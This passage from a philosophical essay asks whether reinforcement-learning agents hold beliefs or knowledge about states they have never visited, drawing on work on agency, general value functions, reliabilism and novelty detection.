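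MuZero is harder to classify because its model learned to predict only what mattered for its original goal. If the goal changes, the model's internal codes may lack the information the new goal requires. An agent can therefore be designed with a model and still lack informational states that are fully separate from its motivation.

Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a stricter version of the requirement that beliefs be open to revision. The philosopher Grace Helton argues that people have a belief only if they ought to change it in response to strong counter-evidence, and that they ought to do so only if they can. An agent may meet this requirement even when its weights are frozen, as they are in most evaluations. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that language models can still change their responses when new evidence appears in the prompt. The same argument could be made for recurrent networks.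 Those in the odour experiments kept their weights fixed after training, but their activity changed as the expected reward failed to arrive.

Counter-evidence about an unvisited state has to come from other states. An evaluator could let an agent with a memory find traps in the green rooms of several other mazes, then return it to the corridor whose green room it has not entered. If the agent now expects a trap on the right, it has revised its expectation about that room without visiting it. The evaluator should also check that the agent still presses buttons in blue rooms. An agent that did not distinguish blue rooms from green ones would become wary of both, which would show that it had learned something but not that it had drawn a conclusion about green rooms.

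### Concepts that can be recombined

Anyone who can think that the river is north of the mountain can also think that the mountain is north of the river. Fodor and others take this as evidence that thoughts consist of parts that people can rearrange. Such parts would explain how people form beliefs about situations they have never encountered. An agent that could represent "green room" and "trap" separately could combine them to represent a trap in a green room, even if every trap it had encountered was in a blue room.

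In *How a Minimal Learning Agent can Infer the Existence of Unobserved Variables*, Eva, Ried and colleagues (2022) note that many philosophers attribute beliefs to animals only if the animals have concepts of this kind. They built a simple learning agent to see whether it could acquire such concepts. The agent faced 27 objects, identified only by number, and six possible experiments, such as weighing an object or moving it past a compass. In each of five million training rounds, it received one object, chose an experiment and predicted which of three results would follow. It received a reward for a correct prediction.

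In an experiment by Eva and colleagues, every object had a mass, a size and an electric charge, each with three possible values, and each property determined the results of two experiments. The agent was told none of this, and an agent could have memorised the correct result for each of the 162 combinations of object and experiment without discovering it. Eva and colleagues gave their agent additional internal structure in which it could represent these hidden variables, and defined how an outside observer could recognise them there.

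Agents that had identified the variables did noticeably better at applying their knowledge to new experiences. This is plausible because an agent that hits a new object and finds it heavy can predict what the scale will show, even though it has never weighed that object. An agent that only memorises results has to guess, and will be right a third of the time. Before the first experiment, though, both agents have to guess, because the number on an object is arbitrary and unrelated to its mass. Concepts let an agent form a belief about something new, but it still needs some evidence about the particular case.

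The study reports a correlation between having the variables and generalising well, in a world where exactly one property fully determined the result of each experiment. Real environments rarely separate their properties so neatly. The agent also had nothing to plan for, because the next object arrived at random regardless of what the agent predicted. By Butlin's standard for goals, an agent in this study could therefore have the concepts that beliefs are supposed to need without having any goals for those beliefs to serve.

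### Acting for reasons

A belief often gives someone a reason to act, so one way to approach the question is to ask whether agents can act for reasons. Butlin (2023) argues in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* that some can. He thinks reinforcement-learning systems in general meet plausible conditions for a minimal kind of agency. Those that use a model to search forward through possible futures also represent what each action would lead to and how good those outcomes are, and they choose on that basis. Butlin thinks this can reasonably be called acting for reasons, because these systems represent facts that count in favour of their actions, given their goals, and act because of those facts.

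The planner in cell 5 appears to qualify, even with respect to a cell it has never visited. It rejects the left route because that leads to cell 2 and the other route leads to the exit. The case is more complicated if the planner heads for cell 2 after the reward changes and there is a trap there. No fact about the cell then counts in favour of going, but the action still makes sense given what the planner predicted. We would explain a person's mistake of this sort by citing a false belief, so Butlin's argument gives some support to attributing beliefs as well as reasons.

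Dung replies that Butlin has described only goal-directed control, which amounts to choosing actions the way some model-based agents do. Philosophers have often used "acting for reasons" to mean something more demanding. For example, a person's brain predicts the outcomes of possible arm movements using states she can't notice or reflect on, and Dung doubts that these calculations are her reasons. He proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons to endorse or reject them. He leaves open whether a simpler system could act for reasons in another way.

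The planner can't reflect on anything, so it doesn't meet Dung's condition for acting for reasons, but Dung doesn't apply that condition to belief itself. He says some present or near-future model-based agents could conceivably satisfy Newen and Starzak's conditions. The simple planner satisfies them only in part, because it can combine its rule for moves with different rewards but has little else to combine.

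Dung also rejects the idea that a system either is an agent or is not. He compares systems along five dimensions:

- goal-directedness, from merely seeking certain outcomes to calculating how to reach them
- autonomy, which covers starting to act without a prompt and learning instead of relying on built-in knowledge
- efficacy, or how far the system can affect the world without human help
- planning, measured by how far ahead it can make decisions that depend on one another
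- intentionality, or acting for reasons

A game-playing agent can have considerable autonomy, some ability to plan and no intentionality, with low efficacy because it acts only in a virtual world. The straight-line agent, the planner and a language agent can all have an answer for an unvisited state, and comparing them on several such dimensions is more informative than a single verdict on whether they have beliefs.

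Some philosophers think moral conclusions also depend on whether AI systems have beliefs and desires. On one leading theory, a life goes well to the extent that it satisfies the desires of whoever lives it, and on another, knowledge is one of the things that make a life good. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents plausibly have desires and knowledge, so there is a significant chance that things can go well or badly for them. The main objection is that only conscious things can have wellbeing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of desire and knowledge don't require consciousness, and that it would be odd if a system could have the things that make a life good without having wellbeing. Someone who thinks desires matter only when they are felt will not accept this. Even Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat systems much simpler than language agents, such as self-driving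 cars, as hard cases, so their argument gives little reason to think the agents in a six-cell row have wellbeing.

### Two sets of beliefs behind the same behaviour

If an agent has beliefs, its behaviour in familiar situations may not reveal what it believes about unfamiliar ones. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer can infer. They assume the agent chooses whatever its internal model predicts will be best, and they define a belief as any probabilistic statement that follows from this model, such as "treatment A has an 80% chance of working".

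The definition is deliberately easy to satisfy. Everything that follows from the model counts as a belief, so tacit beliefs need no separate treatment. Bellot and colleagues add that the model is only a mathematical description that fits the agent's behaviour, and that they make no claim about what is physically inside the agent.

The model has to be causal, which means that it also determines what would happen if someone set one of the variables by force. The observer needs some assumption to connect it to the real world, and theirs is called grounding. An agent is grounded in an environment if, for every decision d, its model assigns the same probabilities to the outcomes as the environment does:

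P̂(outcomes | do d) = P(outcomes | do d)

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, A and B. It knows exactly how often each treatment works among its training patients, and how this relates to their blood pressure. Doctors want to use it for patients who also take a drug that always brings blood pressure to a good level. Which treatment does the AI believe is better for these patients?

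There are five equally common types of patient, and neither the AI nor the observer can see a patient's type. The table lists the treatments that work for each type in training, then those that work under each of two possible models when everyone takes the second drug.

| Type | Blood pressure in training | Works in training | Works with the drug, first model | Works with the drug, second model |
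|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Good | A | A | A |
| 2 | Poor | A | Neither | B |
| 3 | Poor | B | A | B |
| 4 | Good | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Poor | Neither | A | B |

Both models match the training data perfectly. In training, A works for 60% of patients and B for 40%, so an AI with either model prefers A. With the second drug, the first model predicts success rates of 80% for A and 20% for B. The second predicts 40% for A and 80% for B, so an AI with that model would switch to B, even though nothing in its past behaviour suggested it would.

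Bellot and colleagues also calculate how much the possible beliefs can differ. The second drug changes nothing for types 1 and 4, the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was already good. The observer knows that A works for all of these patients and B works for half of them. The other 60% never had good blood pressure in training, so a model could predict anything for them.

The success rate of A with the drug could therefore be anywhere from 0.4 to 1, and the rate of B anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8. In the worst case for A, its advantage over B is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. In the worst case for B, its advantage over A is 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. An observer could rule out one treatment only if the other's worst-case advantage were above zero. Both are negative, so she can't rule out either. The data still provide some information, since without them both worst-case advantages would be −1.

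How much the observer can infer depends on the share of patients who are familiar, here 40%. If 90% of patients had good blood pressure in training, and each treatment's success rate among them stayed the same, A would succeed in at least 90% of cases with the drug and B in at most 55%. The AI would then certainly choose A. With these success rates, the observer can be sure of the choice once more than two thirds of patients are familiar. As that share falls towards zero, the worst-case figures approach −1, and the observer can eventually infer nothing about the AI's preference from her data.

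Weaker assumptions allow a wider range of beliefs. If the AI's probabilities can be slightly wrong about the training patients, the figures fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. They also fall, to −0.64 and −0.82, if the AI pursues its own idea of health, which agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases the measure counts as healthy. Records from other settings, where someone has already controlled some of the variables, can narrow the range again. But if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any preference.

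These results limit what an observer can infer, and theories of belief differ on what that limit means. Someone who thinks beliefs are only what best explains the behaviour so far must say that the AI has no definite belief about the new patients. A dispositionalist can say that it does, because there is a fact about which treatment it would choose. She could test this, but a single choice of A would show only that the AI puts A's advantage somewhere between 0 and 0.8. Further choices could narrow that range, much as bets about the hatch revealed its probability. A representationalist would instead look for the model itself.

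The agent in the corridor is close to the worst case because it has never entered a green room, so the familiar share is zero. The evaluator can't tell from its training record alone what it believes about the green button. But if she looks inside the network and finds that it merges the two rooms, she has good evidence that the agent will press the button.

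## Decide whether the agent has knowledge of the unvisited state

An agent that merges the blue and green rooms expects the green button to give a reward of 1. If the green room contains a trap, this expectation is false, so it isn't knowledge. If the rooms differ only in wall colour, the expectation is correct, but it may still not be knowledge. *When is a Prediction Knowledge?* (Kearney and Pilarski, 2019) gives the example of someone whose directions to the nearest café are correct only by luck, so we wouldn't say she knew the way.

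On the traditional analysis, knowledge is justified true belief. Kearney and Pilarski set belief aside and ask when an agent's predictions are true and justified. Justification is supposed to exclude luck, but Edmund Gettier argued in 1963 that it doesn't always. Suppose someone glances at a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours earlier. She has an ordinary reason to believe the time it shows, and she is right, but only because she happened to look at the right minute.

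### Knowledge as a set of predictions

One research programme treats everything an agent knows as a set of predictions. Its main tool is the general value function, which Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, developed for robots. An ordinary value adds up future rewards, while a general value function adds up any signal the agent receives:

v(s) = E( c₁ + γ₁c₂ + γ₁γ₂c₃ + … )

Here c₁, c₂ and so on are the signal's next readings. The average assumes the agent follows a certain policy from s onwards, which may differ from the one it actually follows. The factors γ₁, γ₂ and so on can vary with the state, and a factor of 0 ends the sum. If the signal is 1 for every move of a game and γ stays at 1 until the game ends, the result is the expected number of moves left. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) uses this method to predict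 how long equipment will last and how it will fail.

The question "If I turn right and keep walking, will I see a button?" can also take this form, even for an agent that never turns right. In *Representing Knowledge as Predictions (and State as Knowledge)*, Ring (2021) proposes that all knowledge reduces to such predictions. Knowing that your keys are in your pocket means predicting that you would feel them if you put your hand in. The prediction is about a possible future, so you can know where the keys are without reaching for them. Similarly, people who have never lifted a lion can estimate its weight by imagining the attempt.

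Ring also suggests defining knowledge as a representation that generalises well, meaning it accurately predicts the consequences of actions from incomplete information. This definition would make knowledge of unvisited states fairly common, but it seems too generous, because even the CoinRun agents would have satisfied it until someone moved the coin.

In *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge*, White (2015) had a robot learn 2,160 predictions at once while it followed the walls of a pen for over three hours. The predictions covered 53 sensors and 487 features of the robot's input, each over four periods from a tenth of a second to eight seconds. The robot updated all of them in 55 milliseconds, about half of each time step. These predictions were about what would happen if the robot kept behaving as it was, so it could soon check them against its own experience, which it can't do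 for a prediction about a turn it never takes.

### True before anyone checks

Kearney and Pilarski call a prediction truthful to the extent that it matches the return the agent observes. Taken literally, this means that 0.634 is neither true nor false of cell 2 until someone starts the agent there. Sutton and colleagues compare a prediction with the mathematically defined value, which exists whether or not anyone measures it. Their version is better for unvisited states, because a trap makes 0.634 wrong before the agent falls into it. Kearney also argues against treating verification by experience as the basis of truth in *Letting the Agent Take the Wheel* (2023), and puts more weight on whether predictions help with decisions.

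An agent can learn about a policy without following it all the way through. The algorithm Sutton and colleagues use weights past experience by the probability that the policy in question would take each action, divided by the probability that the agent's actual policy would. If the agent turns right on 1% of its trips down the corridor, and the policy in question always turns right, each right turn gets a weight of 100. If the agent never turns right, it has no right turns to weight, and its prediction about the green room must come entirely from generalisation.

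White tested predictions about other policies with excursions, in which the robot followed the policy and recorded the outcome. An excursion into the green room would show whether the prediction was right, but the room would no longer be unvisited.

The justification for the prediction must therefore come from the agent's record in other states. Kearney and Pilarski argue that a record of accuracy matters but is not sufficient. Even a predictor that outputs random numbers can be exactly right at one time step. Its errors would show up in a longer record, but they ask how long the record must be and which states it must include. Nobody can check every state in a realistic environment, and nothing in the world makes one set of states the right one to check.

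As with the collision signal earlier, an estimate that only tracked the elbow angle of a robotic arm had a smaller error than one that anticipated the arm's movements. Kearney and Pilarski conclude that accuracy alone can't justify a prediction. Someone who thinks reliability justifies predictions could reply that they measured the wrong kind of reliability, because the tracking estimate is very unreliable at predicting when the arm will start to move. The example shows only that average error is a poor measure of justification.

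### Reliable over which states?

Reliabilism is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. It suits artificial agents because it doesn't require them to give reasons. But to apply it, we have to choose which process to judge and over what range of cases.

The straight line's estimate for cell 2 shows how much depends on the range. Suppose an estimate counts as correct if it is within 0.05 of the true value.

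| Cases used to judge the straight line | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| Cells 3 to 6, which the agent visited | 100% |
| Cells 1 and 2, without traps | 100% |
| Seven more cells to the left of cell 1, without traps | 0% |
| Cell 2 in many rows, one in ten of which has a trap there | 90% |

How broadly we define the process matters just as much. If the process is "fit this line to cells 3 to 6", its answer for cell 2 without a trap is correct. If it is "fit some formula to cells 3 to 6", only two of the four learners are correct, because the table and the grouped version are off by more than 0.05. Philosophers call this the generality problem.

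Alvin Goldman's barn example, which Kearney and Pilarski discuss, makes the range harder to ignore. A driver sees a real barn and believes it is a barn, but the district is full of fake barn fronts that she couldn't tell from real ones. Many philosophers deny that she knows it is a barn, although her eyesight is excellent. Suppose nine rows in ten have a trap in cell 2, and the agent happens to be in a row without one. Its answer of 0.634 is nearly right, but it would have given the same answer in all the other rows. If we deny that the driver has knowledge, we should also deny that the agent does.

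An evaluator has to choose a range, but the choice need not be arbitrary. If she wants to know whether to rely on the agent in cell 2, the relevant cases are the rows in which someone might realistically start it there. The agent's record in cells 3 to 6 is evidence about those cases only if she has reason to think cell 2 is similar.

### Right by luck and right for a reason

The table learner's 0 for cell 2 is exactly right if the cell contains a trap, but only by luck, because the entry would have been 0 whatever the cell contained. If one row in ten has a trap there, an entry of 0 is right 10% of the time.

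The learner with the feature 0.9^(6−s) is exactly right when there is no trap. It hasn't visited cell 2 either, but its answer is right because it depends on the distance to the exit and the discount, which determine the true value. The same formula gives the right answer for any other cell without a trap, however far to the left.

The reason belongs to the designer who wrote the feature, but that doesn't rule out knowledge, since people also know things because a reliable teacher told them. A stronger objection is that the learner can't tell whether its formula applies to cell 2. Reliabilists usually don't require this, but philosophers who think justification must be available to the knower do. On the second view, none of the four learners knows the value of cell 2, because none has any information about why its answer should be right.

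In a large network, an evaluator first has to find out what an estimate depends on. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, change one thing in a state of the survival game Crafter, keep the rest fixed, and record how the agent's value estimate changes. The agent's inventory of tools and materials strongly affected its estimates, apparently because it indicates how far the episode has progressed and the game offers a finite amount of reward. Inventory may be a good guide to progress in ordinary play, so an evaluator could test the agent in a state where it isn't, for example by giving the agent a full inventory at the start.

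Naderi and colleagues conclude that the value function forms a world model, but their method better supports the narrower claim that its estimates depend on relevant parts of the state. The estimated value can change when a sword is present even if nothing in the network predicts what the sword will do.

### Knowing how to act in a new state

It seems natural to say that the Sokoban agent knows how to solve levels it has never seen, but less natural to say that it knows some fact about each one. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing how to do something from knowing that something is the case. A cyclist may know how to stay upright without knowing any facts about balance.

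Sutton and colleagues similarly distinguish two kinds of learner in their robot. Some predict what happens under a given policy, so they learn something like declarative facts. Others try to find the best policy for a goal, and so learn how to achieve it. But both kinds store what they learn as value estimates, so we can't tell which kind of knowledge an agent has from the form in which it is stored.

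It is often safer to describe an agent's success in a new state as know-how, because an agent can act well even when its estimates are inaccurate. The agent that overestimates the value of both actions in the blue room tenfold still presses the button, so it may know how to get the reward without knowing how large the reward is.

Success by luck still doesn't count as know-how. One successful press in a green room is therefore weak evidence. The six-cell agent's journey from cell 2 to the exit is also weak evidence, because that agent can only move right and would reach the exit whatever it had learned. The agent should succeed across a range of new states that call for different actions, and the evaluator again has to choose that range.

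Some philosophers reply that know-how is knowledge of facts. On their view, knowing how to reach the exit means knowing that a particular route leads there. If they are right, calling the agent's success know-how doesn't avoid the question of whether the agent knows facts. Even if Ryle is right, the agent can know how to act in the green room without representing the room while it is still in the corridor.

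### Registering that a state is new

The straight-line agent computes 0.634 for cell 2 the same way it computes 0.724 for cell 3, and neither number shows which cell the agent has visited. Kearney, Günther and Pilarski (2022), in *Prediction, Knowledge, and Explainability*, point out that an agent can't tell how reliable an estimate is from the estimate alone. Kearney and Oxton (2019), in *Making Meaning*, similarly observe that a general value function blends all the agent's experience of similar situations, so it can't identify a wall as the same one the agent bumped into 100 steps ago. The agent needs some additional signal to register that a state is new.

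The simplest signal is a count of visits. In a large environment the agent has to estimate the count, for example with a model that gives each state a probability. If one more sighting raises a state's probability from p to p′, the estimated number of earlier visits is

N = p(1 − p′) / (p′ − p)

If the model's probability for a state rises from 0.04 to 0.0495 after it trains on that state once more, the estimated visit count is 4. The estimate can be positive for a state the agent has never visited, because the model may already assign that state a high probability if it resembles others.

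Another signal is disagreement among several networks trained on the same data from different random initial weights. Training makes their outputs similar on visited states, but the outputs may still differ on unvisited ones.

In random network distillation, a network with fixed random weights turns each state into a list of numbers. A second network trains on visited states to reproduce those numbers, so a large error suggests that the state is new. The numbers for a given state never change, which avoids a problem with using next-state prediction errors to detect new states. An agent predicting fair coin tosses will keep making errors however many tosses it has seen.

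Whether any of these signals marks cell 2 as new depends on how the networks or counters treat similar cells.

| Signal | Marks cell 2 as new | Misses cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Visit count | A separate counter for each cell | One counter for cells 1 to 3 |
| Disagreement | Tables with different initial entries | Straight lines fitted to the same four cells |
| Error on a random network | Both networks have a separate entry for each cell | Both networks are straight lines in the cell number |

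The versions on the right fail because they generalise. Several straight lines fitted to the same four cells all give cell 2 a value of 0.634, so they agree about a cell that none of them has data on. An agent that merges the blue and green rooms is likewise prone to treat the green room as familiar if its novelty signal uses the same internal states as its policy. The signal is then weakest where the agent is most likely to misapply what it has learned. A separate detector that keeps wall colour would flag the green room, but it would also flag any change of wallpaper.

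Giving the networks different data can make them disagree most about the unvisited cell. A line fitted to cells 3 and 4 gives cell 2 a value of 0.648, and one fitted to cells 5 and 6 gives it 0.600. These values differ by 0.048, more than the two lines differ on any visited cell. But if cell 2 contains a trap, both values are wrong by at least 0.6 and still differ by only 0.048. Disagreement can therefore be a sign that the data don't determine the value, but it doesn't measure how wrong the estimates are.

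Tests on robots have mostly measured surprise rather than knowledge of unvisited states. White's measure of surprise rises when a prediction's recent errors are consistently larger than its usual random variation. In one test, a robot stalled in front of a lamp after about 80 seconds, its predictions of future light became badly wrong, and the measure rose. In another, White placed a load on a small robot that had learned to predict its battery current while spinning. The measure jumped, and the robot kept spinning until it had learned the new current level. Several seconds later, the measure jumped again when the robot met a situation that was new in terms of its features.

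The measure worked in these demonstrations, but it responds only after the agent has made errors, so it gives an agent in the corridor no warning about the green room. Kearney and colleagues also discuss using an estimate's variance as a sign of its certainty. They note that certainty alone doesn't distinguish a prediction the agent has just begun to learn from one that is still poor after long experience, and suggest measuring learning progress as well.

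### Known ignorance

Suppose the table learner also counts its visits to each cell. For cell 2 it has a value of 0 and a count of 0. The value is right only if there is a trap, but the count is right either way, and the counting process is reliable for every cell. By the reliabilist's standard, the count is a much better candidate for knowledge than the value. But it is information about the agent's own history, not about what cell 2 contains.

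An agent has known ignorance of a state only if it also uses the visit count to treat its value estimate for that state as unsupported. Lowering the value of every unfamiliar state, as many offline methods do, isn't enough, because the agent then treats unknown states and bad states alike. The optimistic agents in the grid world had the opposite problem, since they treated unknown states as good.

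Giving the agent a chance to look before it chooses can separate these cases. Suppose an agent has learned that one row in ten has a trap in cell 2, and it can either play the row or take a sure reward of 0.5. Playing is worth 0.590 on average. If the agent can look into cell 2 first, it can play when there is no trap and take the sure reward when there is one, which is worth 0.9 × 0.656 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.640. It should therefore give up as much as 0.05 of reward to look into cell 2, and nothing to look into cell 3, which it already knows. An agent that gives up reward to look into cell 2 but not cell 3 is treating the contents of cell 2 as unknown. An agent that only avoids cell 2 may have a low estimate of its value.

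An agent can know something about a state it has never visited. Someone who adds 68 and 57 for the first time can know the answer, and the learner with the well-chosen feature may know the value of cell 2 in a world where traps never occur. A visit count of 0 means that the agent hasn't checked its answer there. Whether it knows the answer depends on how well it generalises to such cases. An agent can also be wrong about a state it has visited many times if someone has installed a trap there since its last visit.

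The agent can also have this kind of knowledge about a state it isn't in. When the planner in cell 5 simulates moving left to cell 2, it can look up that cell's count and find that it has never been there. It could then prefer a tested route, or visit the cell if the information is worth the trip. The count doesn't distinguish unvisited cells from nonexistent ones, so if the planner simulates going on to cell 0, which doesn't exist, it will also find a count of 0.
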